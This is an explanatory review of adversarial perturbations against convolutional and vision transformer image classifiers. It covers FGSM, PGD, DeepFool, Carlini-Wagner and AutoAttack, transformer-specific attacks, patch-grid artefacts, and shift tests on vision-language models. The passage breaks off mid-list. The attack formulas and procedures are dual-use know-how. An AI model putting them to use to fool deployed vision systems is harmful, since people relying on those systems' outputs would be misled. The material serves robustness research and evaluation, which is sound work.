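# Adversarial perturbations in convolutional and transformer vision models, and how people perceive them

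## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how do convolutional and transformer models read an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a vision model gives a different output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. The labels are usually the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. The two families of classifier covered here are convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image, and vision transformers (ViTs), introduced in 2020, which cut the image into square patches and combine information across all the patches. Perturbations can fool both, and experiments are needed to find out whether the two families fail in the same way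 and whether human vision shares any of the weakness.

The standard example of an adversarial perturbation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, then labelled the panda a gibbon.

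Random noise of that size would do almost nothing, because the direction of the change matters far more than its amount. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random noise with computed perturbations on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

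Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to addition. A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and sums the results. If each of n inputs shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum increases by ε × n × the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so shifts that are negligible individually can add up to a large one. Other explanations exist.

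### Size, aim and access

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how it is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, shifting every value by one grey level gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 for both norms, so this perturbation is smaller than the first by L2 but 255 times larger by L-infinity.

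Experimenters usually fix a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), and search for the most damaging change within it. With an L-infinity budget of one grey level, no pixel value may change by more than one. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely used attack library, states that a larger epsilon fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to detect. Findings about human observers are therefore hard to interpret unless the budget is known.

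Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) define it as maximising the model's loss, which measures how badly its output fits the correct label, within the budget. A targeted attack tries to make the model give one chosen label. Szegedy and colleagues did this by searching for the smallest L2 change that would produce the chosen label. They showed varied photographs that, after perturbation, were all labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. The average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. Studies of people depend on this distinction, because an experimenter can test whether observers lean towards "ostrich" only if the perturbation was designed to produce that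 label.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) computed their perturbations this way in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and tries it on another. Szegedy and colleagues had found that many perturbations also worked on networks with different layers or different training images. Any attack on human observers is a transfer attack, because nobody has the weights of a person's visual system. Experimenters have to compute the perturbations on a source model, and the choice of model may matter.

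### One image through a convolutional network

The picture reaches the network as three grids of 224 by 224 numbers, for red, green and blue. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a family of CNNs whose first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this with the same weights until it has covered the image. Each filter produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers that shows where its pattern occurs in the image.

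Because the weights are the same everywhere, an object that moves across the picture produces much the same responses in a new place. Neighbouring windows overlap because the window is seven pixels wide but moves only two pixels at a time. A pixel away from the border falls inside about twelve windows, at a different position in each.

A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which reduces the grid to 56 by 56. Further layers, whose spatial filters are only 3 by 3, shrink it in stages to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. The network then averages the values across the grid and converts the averages into 1,000 scores, one per category.

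A unit's receptive field is the part of the image it depends on, and this field is wider in deeper layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that each extra layer adds to the field's width and each reduction of the grid multiplies it. In the 50-layer ResNet, a unit in the first layer depends on a square 7 pixels wide. The width is 11 pixels after pooling and 35 by the end of the 56-by-56 stage, still less than a sixth of the image's width.

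Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field influence it through many paths and outlying pixels through few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. Even the field's full width therefore overstates how much of the image strongly affects the unit. Luo and colleagues showed, for simplified networks, that the effective width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured trained ResNets and found broadly the same pattern, with fields that are highly local in early layers and widen gradually with depth.

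### The same image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed a text transformer as little as they could, giving it square patches of an image instead of words. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The model multiplies each patch's values by the same learned matrix to obtain a vector, which has 768 entries in the "Base" size of the model. This step is called the patch embedding.

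As Shao and colleagues note, the patch-embedding step is itself a convolution, with a filter 16 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time. Unlike the windows in a ResNet's first layer, these windows are large and never overlap, so every pixel enters exactly one patch. Two adjacent pixels on either side of a patch border go into separate vectors, through weights from opposite edges of the filter. The borders lie in the same places in every image.

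Cutting the image into patches discards their layout, so the model adds to each patch's vector a learned position embedding that marks where the patch came from. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence and computes the label from that token's final state.

The resulting 197 vectors then pass through 12 blocks, each of which begins with self-attention. For every vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that it obtains with learned matrices. To update patch i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every patch, divides by the square root of the key's length, and rescales the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). The new content for patch i is the average of all the values under those weights:

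attention = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v

where d is the length of a query or key. The Base model runs 12 such operations, or heads, side by side in each block. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the next block begins.

A single attention layer can therefore carry information between opposite corners of the image, while a ResNet needs many layers to do so. The attention weights also vary from image to image, whereas a convolutional filter's weights are fixed after training. A perturbation can thus change both what a patch contains and how much each patch contributes to the others.

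A ViT does not have to use this freedom, because attention can also imitate a convolution, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. Raghu and colleagues found that in models trained on a private Google collection of about 300 million images, some heads in the lowest layers drew on nearby patches and others drew on the whole picture. When the researchers trained large ViTs on ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million images, the lowest layers did not learn to work locally, and the models performed much worse. How a ViT processes an image therefore depends partly on its training data, so an apparent difference between a ViT and a CNN can be due to their training sets.

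### Designs that borrow from both

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried the simplest mixture, a hybrid, alongside the pure ViT. A CNN processes the image first, and the transformer receives patches of the CNN's output instead of raw pixels.

Swin, which Liu, Lin and colleagues presented in *Swin Transformer* (2021), keeps attention but restores much of a CNN's spatial structure. It starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention inside windows of 7 by 7 patches. The next layer shifts the windows by about half their width, so information can pass between the previous layer's windows. Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages, and for a 224-pixel image its grids measure 56, 28, 14 and 7 on a side, the same as a ResNet's.

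Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by starting with a ResNet and replacing its parts one by one with counterparts from transformers. They gave it a first layer of non-overlapping 4 by 4 patches, wider filters of 7 by 7, and fewer non-linear steps between layers, but no attention. Before changing the architecture, they retrained the 50-layer ResNet with a transformer's training recipe, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. So some of the accuracy people credited to transformers evidently came from how they were trained.

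These designs are useful because the labels "convolutional" and "transformer" combine three differences: whether the first layer's windows overlap, how far each later layer reaches across the image, and how the model is trained. If a feature of ViT perturbations comes from cutting the image into patches, we would expect to find it in ConvNeXt too, whereas a feature that comes from attention should be absent there.

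### "Imperceptible", and three questions about people

Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible and supported this with example images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than one grey level, because an 8-bit file discards them. This reasoning is sound for file precision, but it doesn't establish which differences people can see.

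The assumption nevertheless became part of the definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial perturbations with pairs of pictures that look identical to a human. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) says that the interesting cases confuse a model but not a human, and takes this to mean that the change is imperceptible. But being confused by a change is different from noticing it. Someone may see that a photograph has a strange texture and still have no doubt that it shows a panda. Someone might also notice nothing wrong and yet be slightly more likely to answer "gibbon".

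A perturbation that is invisible in a photograph can still contain a pattern that people recognize. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a case in which averaging the perturbations from several networks revealed the shape of a frog. But when Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the perturbation that best makes a simple digit classifier confuse 3s with 7s, they judged that people would not readily connect it with either digit.

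It helps to keep three questions apart:

- **Do people detect the change?** An experimenter can show an original and its perturbed copy and ask which one somebody has altered. The score measures detectability. It tells us nothing about what people take the picture to show.
- **Does the change sway their judgement?** Here the observer says what the picture shows, and the experimenter checks whether answers shift towards the class that the perturbation was computed to suggest. This shift is perceptual bias. Testing for it takes a control of equal size, since any disturbance may make a picture harder to recognise and so produce more wrong answers of every kind.
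- **Which of two perturbed images do people find more like a named class?** An observer sees two perturbed pandas, perhaps one made with a CNN and one with a ViT, and picks the one that looks more like a gibbon.

The last of these is the most direct way to compare source models, and the easiest to overinterpret. Observers can consistently choose the same picture as more gibbon-like while remaining certain that both show pandas. Their preference is evidence that one perturbation carries more of whatever people associate with gibbons, but not that anyone would mistake the panda for a gibbon.

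## How are perturbations computed for each kind of model?

The standard white-box attacks work the same way on CNNs and ViTs. They need only the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image, which for a 224×224 RGB image is a list of 150,528 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient for either kind of model, as it does for the weights during training. The attack then adjusts the image and leaves the weights fixed.

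In symbols, the untargeted attack that Shao and colleagues define is:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, x′ the perturbed image and L the loss. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. Every pixel value must also stay between 0 and 255. No formula gives the exact solution for a deep network, so attacks search for good approximate solutions in different ways.

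### One step along the gradient

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1 or −1. The attack raises a pixel value by ε if an increase would raise the loss, and lowers it by ε otherwise. It ignores the size of each entry because an L-infinity budget lets every pixel change by up to ε, and a smaller change would leave part of that budget unused.

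For a linear model this single step is the best possible attack. Suppose a linear classifier separates pandas from gibbons by multiplying each of the 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "panda". Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let a photograph score +3, which the usual logistic conversion turns into a 95% probability of "panda". One grey level is 1/255 on this scale, so a shift of one level changes the total by only 0.00004. If every value moves one level in the harmful direction, the total changes by

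150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score drops to −2.9 and the probability of "panda" to about 5%. If each value instead moves one level up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388.

When Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on their linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They needed a budget of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, partly because a digit image has only 784 pixel values over which small shifts can add up.

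Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its FGSM-perturbed copy. The path crossed many of the small regions where the network is exactly linear, more than paths in random directions did, and the paper concludes that this contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the target class's score rose almost in a straight line between an image and its perturbed copy, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, because the score may bend slightly many times and still rise nearly in a straight line overall. The gradient at the original image can then give a useful direction, but it may not stay useful across the whole perturbation budget.

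### Many small steps, with clipping

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as the image changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
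2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip: if a value now lies more than ε from its original, bring it back to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for values below 0 or above 255.
5. Return to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

With a budget of four grey levels, a pixel value that began at 120 must stay between 116 and 124. If it is at 123.5 and the next step adds 1, clipping returns it to 124. A value that began at 253 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value. The limits are set relative to the original image, so the total change cannot exceed the budget however many steps the attack takes. For a targeted attack, the experimenter replaces y with the chosen label and moves each pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss.

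The extra rounds make the attack succeed much more often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a 50-layer ResNet with a budget of 16 grey levels. FGSM's single step fooled it on 49.2% of images, and ten steps of 1.6 levels fooled it on 99.6%. FGSM therefore failed on about half of the images even though nearly all of them had a successful perturbation within the budget.

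The two methods also produce different patterns. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε. In the ten-step attack, a pixel value changes by the full 16 levels only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and a value whose gradient keeps changing sign ends near its original value. Comparing how CNN and ViT perturbations look therefore requires using the same method for both.

One method applied to one image can produce many different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were all similar, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But the perturbations were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. The angles matter more for studying patterns, because they show that a feature seen in one perturbation may come from its starting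 point. Averages over many images or restarts are therefore safer evidence.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, while other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the panda example, the label changes once the score falls by 3, which takes a shift of about half a grey level per pixel value. A smallest-change attack stops just past that point. An attack with a one-level limit continues until the model gives "gibbon" a probability of 95%.

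*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the smallest perturbation that changes a deep network's label by extending the solution for linear models. If a linear model with weights w gives an image x the score f(x), the smallest L2 change that brings the score to zero is −f(x)·w/‖w‖². DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary with each other label, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, and enlarges the total perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary.

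On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool because DeepFool minimises the L2 norm, whereas FGSM changes every pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one FGSM perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so the easier images were perturbed more than necessary.

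Carlini and Wagner put size and success into one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(largest other score − score of the target, −κ)

δ is the perturbation, and the scores are the model's outputs before it turns them into probabilities. With κ = 0, the second term reaches zero once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes. With a larger κ, the model must misclassify the image more confidently. The constant c sets the balance between the terms. The attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds, because a smaller value changes the image too little to change its label and a larger one makes the perturbation bigger than necessary.

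Image files store whole grey levels, so rounding can partly undo such small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images and, where this weakened the attack, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, a convolutional network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

The choice between the two approaches affects any comparison of architectures. A fixed budget holds the size of the perturbation constant, but one model may end up far more confident in its error than the other. A smallest-change attack moves images just past each model's decision boundary, so the perturbations are smaller for the model that is easier to fool. Observers could then find that model's perturbations harder to see simply because of their size.

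### AutoAttack

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the search may have been poor. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons PGD can fail. When a model is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of this loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

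Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far
- the same search with a different loss, which doesn't change if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels
- FAB, a smallest-change attack, aimed at the same nine labels
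- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches by random trial changes, with 5,000 queries to the model

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. On one defended classifier of small photographs, accuracy was 89.5% under the first attack and zero under the second.

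AutoAttack has since become a common reference. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defended models. Shao and colleagues also used AutoAttack to compare ViTs with CNNs.

### Converting between the two norms

Croce and Hein tested ImageNet models with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 or an L2 budget of 3, both on the scale from 0 to 1. Neither budget is simply the stricter one. For an image with n pixel values,

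‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

and the two sides are equal when every value moves by the same amount. On an image with 150,528 values, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 therefore permits an L2 norm of up to 388/255, or about 1.5, and a budget of 4/255 permits about 6.1, twice the L2 budget of 3.

The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because an L2 budget of 1.5 also lets two pixel values change from 0 to 255 (an L2 norm of √2 ≈ 1.41). It also depends on image size. Changing every pixel value by one grey level in a 32 by 32 colour image gives an L2 norm of only 0.22. An L2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the resolution, and results for a CNN attacked under one norm are not comparable with results for a ViT attacked under the other.

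### Why a single step misleads when the architectures differ

Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked ViTs and ResNets with a budget of one grey level, using both FGSM and PGD with eight steps of an eighth of a level. ViTs compared less favourably with ResNets under FGSM than under PGD. Among models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 13 million images, ResNets were more robust than comparable ViTs to FGSM but less robust to PGD. Among models trained only on the smaller ImageNet set, ViTs appeared more robust to both attacks, by a wider margin under PGD.

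The likely cause, they suggest, is the patch embedding. If that layer turns a patch's pixel values p into the vector z = Ep, backpropagation reverses the step with the same matrix E:

gradient at the pixels = Eᵀ · (gradient at z)

In a vision transformer, all the pixels in a patch get their gradients from one vector through one fixed linear map, so even the first gradient can contain a pattern coordinated across the whole 16-by-16-pixel patch. In a ResNet, the gradient passes back through many layers of small filters, and the gradient at each pixel is then the sum of contributions from about a dozen overlapping windows. If the suggestion is right, a coordinated pattern takes several steps to emerge in a ResNet, whereas FGSM takes only one.

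Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. One test would be to replace the patch embedding with a few small overlapping convolutions, keep the attention layers, and see whether the gap between the two attacks closes.

As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can only set an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may still succeed. Whatever the cause, FGSM overestimates robustness more for ResNets than for ViTs, so a ranking based on it partly reflects how well a single step suits each architecture. Iterated attacks reduce this bias, and a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack reduces it further.

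### Attacks designed for transformers

PGD can fool a ViT without modification if the attacker has the model's weights. Researchers design transformer-specific attacks mainly for other purposes, such as making perturbations that also fool unseen models or testing whether attention itself has weaknesses. These methods change which patches the attack works on, how gradients flow back through the model, or the objective the attack maximises.

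Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed that an ordinary PGD attack of less than one grey level hardly altered a ViT's attention maps, which record how much weight each patch gives to every other. Their attack, *Patch-Fool*, selects the patch that receives the most total attention in one of the middle layers. It then changes that patch to raise both the classification loss and the attention that the other patches give it. The pixel changes have no size limit but stay within one or a few patches, so the result is one or a few noisy squares rather than a faint change to the whole picture.

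A second group of methods modifies the gradient during backpropagation to the pixels. In a ViT, each patch's vector, or token, has its own gradient in every block, and a few very large ones can dominate the update. The perturbation may then exploit peculiarities of the source model. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews two remedies. Token gradient regularisation suppresses the extreme gradients, and gradient normalisation scaling strengthens the moderate ones.

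Gao and colleagues object that both methods judge a gradient only by its size, which doesn't show whether the gradient reflects something other models share. Their method, COGO, works on the layers that compute queries, keys and values. If two channels in these layers carry largely the same information, COGO treats them as redundant and reduces their gradients, to as little as a tenth of their original size. In their tests, this raised attack success on unseen ViTs by an average of 7.2% over gradient normalisation. The attacker cannot inspect the target model, so redundancy is only a stand-in for what is peculiar to the source model.

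An attack can also include attention in the quantity it maximises. Wang and colleagues train a second network to produce perturbations that fool the source model, shift its attention map away from the one for the original image, and give attention maps that differ from one perturbation to the next. They use "attention map" broadly to include heat maps of the regions that influenced the label, which attackers can also compute for a CNN. In their benchmark, several recent gradient-based attacks did no better than an older one under identical settings, which is a reason for caution about new methods in general.

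Some of these designs build a pattern into the search, which makes it harder to study what ViT perturbations look like. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, attack models that return only their top label. To shorten the search, their method divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and alters only the 9 coarsest of the 256 frequency components in each colour channel of a block. The resulting perturbations can therefore only be coarse patterns that follow the patch grid.

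COGO amplifies middle and low frequencies before computing each gradient, on the premise that ViTs rely on them. Its closest competitor, which combines gradient normalisation with high-frequency adaptation, amplifies high frequencies on the same kinds of model. Perturbations from either method are therefore poor evidence of which frequencies a ViT is sensitive to. Plain PGD, run with the same settings on CNNs and ViTs, is a better basis for comparing their frequency sensitivity.

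## What spatial patterns do the perturbations show?

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the perturbations that their one-grey-level PGD attack produced for two ViTs and two ResNets, amplifying them to make them visible. All four models were pre-trained on Google's collection of 300 million images. The ViT perturbations lined up with the borders between patches, while the ResNet perturbations showed no such grid and looked "more spatially incoherent". In both families, the changes were largest around the foreground object.

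All three observations come from looking at example images. Comparing edge strength at patch borders with edge strength elsewhere would quantify the first. "Incoherent" is even less precise, since it may mean fine-grained (high in spatial frequency) or only that viewers see no structure.

### Why a patch grid can appear

In a ViT, the gradient at the pixels of patch i is Eᵀgᵢ, where E is the shared patch-embedding matrix and gᵢ is the gradient at that patch's vector. For a single pixel value this is the dot product of gᵢ with one column of E, the column that holds that pixel's weights. Consider two pixels on either side of a vertical border, the last in a row of patch 1 and the first in the same row of patch 2:

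last pixel of patch 1: e₁₆ · g₁

first pixel of patch 2: e₁ · g₂

The two expressions share no terms. The weights e₁₆ and e₁ come from opposite edges of the patch, and g₁ and g₂ are separate signals. But the gradients at pixels 15 and 16 of patch 1 both contain g₁, so they will be similar if the learned weights vary smoothly.

Suppose the weights rise steadily from −1 at a patch's left edge to +1 at its right edge, and two side-by-side patches both have a signal of 1. The gradient rises from −1 to +1 across the first patch, drops back to −1 at the border, and rises again across the second. A signed step then darkens the left half of each patch and brightens the right half, which leaves a sharp edge at the border.

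In a ResNet, by contrast, two adjacent pixels away from the image border share at least nine of the first layer's overlapping windows, and the contributions to the gradient don't all change at once across any line in the image.

A CNN's gradient can also contain grids. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains that layers which skip positions leave a checkerboard in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example, a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. If the loss is the sum of the outputs, every 2 by 2 block of pixels receives three gradients of +1 and one of −1. The ResNet-50 has a more extreme case deeper in the network, where some filters cover one position and skip the next. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out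 that such a layer passes gradient to only a quarter of its input positions. These grids are mostly finer than a ViT's, and overlapping filters blur them. They may contribute to the incoherent look of a ResNet perturbation.

The derivation shows only that jumps at patch borders are possible. In the Base model, E is a 768 × 768 matrix. If it is invertible, suitable signals gᵢ could produce any pattern, including one that runs smoothly across every border. Whether a grid appears therefore depends on what the model has learned.

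Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, looked for the learned part of the pattern. For each of many publicly available models, they computed the gradient on 1,000 images, either photographs or random noise, and summed the results into a map of how sensitive the model is to each pixel. The ViT maps repeated from patch to patch, and sensitivity was higher near the centre of each patch than at its edges. Deng and Zhou attribute this to the shared embedding weights, which would explain why the pattern repeats but not why the centre is more sensitive. When they trained a ViT from scratch on ImageNet, the difference between centre and edge developed gradually. It persisted under some other training methods, but they also obtained ViTs with different maps. They call these training experiments preliminary.

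They suggest that weaker gradients at the edges make the patch outlines emerge during an attack. Under PGD this can happen only indirectly, because the size of its steps doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. A weak gradient may change sign more often between steps, so the moves cancel. In an attack whose steps do depend on the gradient's size, such as Carlini and Wagner's, the effect would be direct.

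### Patches or attention?

A ViT differs from a ResNet in its attention layers as well as its patches, so the grid could come from either. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) also tested the MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. They computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern meant to fool a model on many images, with a budget of ten grey levels. They saw tiles in the patterns for both the ViTs and the Mixers, and attributed them to the division into patches. This too is a judgement by eye, but tiles in a model without attention are good evidence that the grid doesn't require attention.

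Swin fits the same account. Its patches are 4 pixels wide, and Deng and Zhou's sensitivity map for it divides into 4 by 4 regions that are again most sensitive at the centre. ConvNeXt would be a better test because it has patches but no attention, whereas Swin has both. Croce and Hein (2022) attacked ConvNeXt in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, but they compared how often the attacks failed and did not compare the spatial layout of the perturbations. If the derivation is right, ConvNeXt's perturbations should tend to have a four-pixel grid, which would be much harder to see by eye than a ViT's.

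### Shifting the perturbation off the grid

If a perturbation depends on the patch grid, it should lose more of its effect when moved by a few pixels than when moved by a whole patch. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested this on DeiT, a ViT that performs well when trained only on ImageNet, and on ResNets that they trained the same way. They replaced one 16 by 16 square of the image, aligned with DeiT's grid, with an adversarial pattern, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Then they moved the pattern sideways without recomputing it. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each model.

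| Model | Original position | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 16 pixels | Moved 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 0.27 | 8.43 | 4.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 2.54 | 29.15 | 18.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Shifting the pattern by one pixel ruined its effect on every model, so fragility under small shifts is not peculiar to transformers. In this comparison, only transformers showed a partial recovery of the effect at shifts of 16 and 32 pixels. Gu and colleagues describe the realigned pattern as "highly effective", which overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the pattern lost most of its effect. The effect evidently depends on the pattern's position in the image as well as its alignment with the patch grid. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that on DeiT, a perturbation computed for the central patch also worked on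 neighbouring patches but poorly on distant ones.

Croce and Hein used a square of fixed size and recomputed the attack at each position. On DeiT-small, squares that exactly covered one patch raised the loss much more than squares centred on a corner where four patches meet. They saw no particular difference on ResNet-50, or on XCiT, a transformer with convolutional layers between its attention steps. Alignment mattered little in practice, because an attacker who could choose the position reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to zero with either kind of square.

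These squares are conspicuous, and a faint perturbation of the whole image might behave differently. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) tested this in *SmoothShift* on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, models that encode images in patches and answer questions about them. They shifted each perturbed image cyclically, so that pixels leaving one side re-entered at the other. Most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but accuracy fell again at shifts of exactly one and two patch widths. In their example for LLaVA, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, a three-pixel shift restored the correct answer but a 14-pixel shift did not.

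This is the best measured evidence that faint, whole-image perturbations depend on the patch grid. The shift moves the photograph along with the perturbation, but accuracy on unperturbed images stayed fairly stable, so damage to the photograph can't explain the dips. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on a CNN, and a ResNet might show its own dips at multiples of the spacing between its windows.

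There is less evidence for self-supervised ViTs, which learn from unlabelled images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a defence for one of them, DINOv2, that shifts the image several times and takes the median of the results. The defence relies on the premise that perturbations are tightly coupled to the grid, for which the paper cites Gu and colleagues' work on conspicuous squares.

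### Foreground, centre and edge

Deng and Zhou's ViT maps gave more weight to patches at the edge of the image, even though the main object in the photographs was usually central. This seems to conflict with the observation that perturbations are strongest around the foreground, but the two results describe different things. A perturbation is made for one image and can follow its object, while the maps sum over 1,000 images and so bring out sensitivity that stays in the same place regardless of content.

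Gu and colleagues measured how the success of their square attack varied with its position. The success rate was about the same everywhere on DeiT and highest near the centre on the ResNets. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so the researchers repeated the ResNet test on images with the object in a corner. The central positions still worked best. They also attacked DeiT on images with central objects, and the success rate stayed even across positions. They tentatively suggest that the ResNets are more vulnerable at the centre because central pixels influence more of the network's units than corner pixels do.

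When a ResNet perturbation is strongest around a central object, this may be partly because the object is in the centre of the image. Photographs with off-centre subjects would separate the effect of position from the effect of the object, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Two images with one stripe each

Photographs contain so much detail that it is hard to tell what a perturbation adds. Benz and colleagues removed the detail by training networks on two grey images, each 224 pixels wide, one with a vertical black stripe through the middle and the other with a horizontal one. They trained a CNN, a ViT and a fully connected network, in which each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. Each network had between 4.5 and 5 million parameters.

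An attack on the vertical-stripe image has to add evidence for a horizontal stripe, and the three networks led to different ways of doing so:

- The CNN's perturbation repeated stripes of the opposite orientation all over the image.
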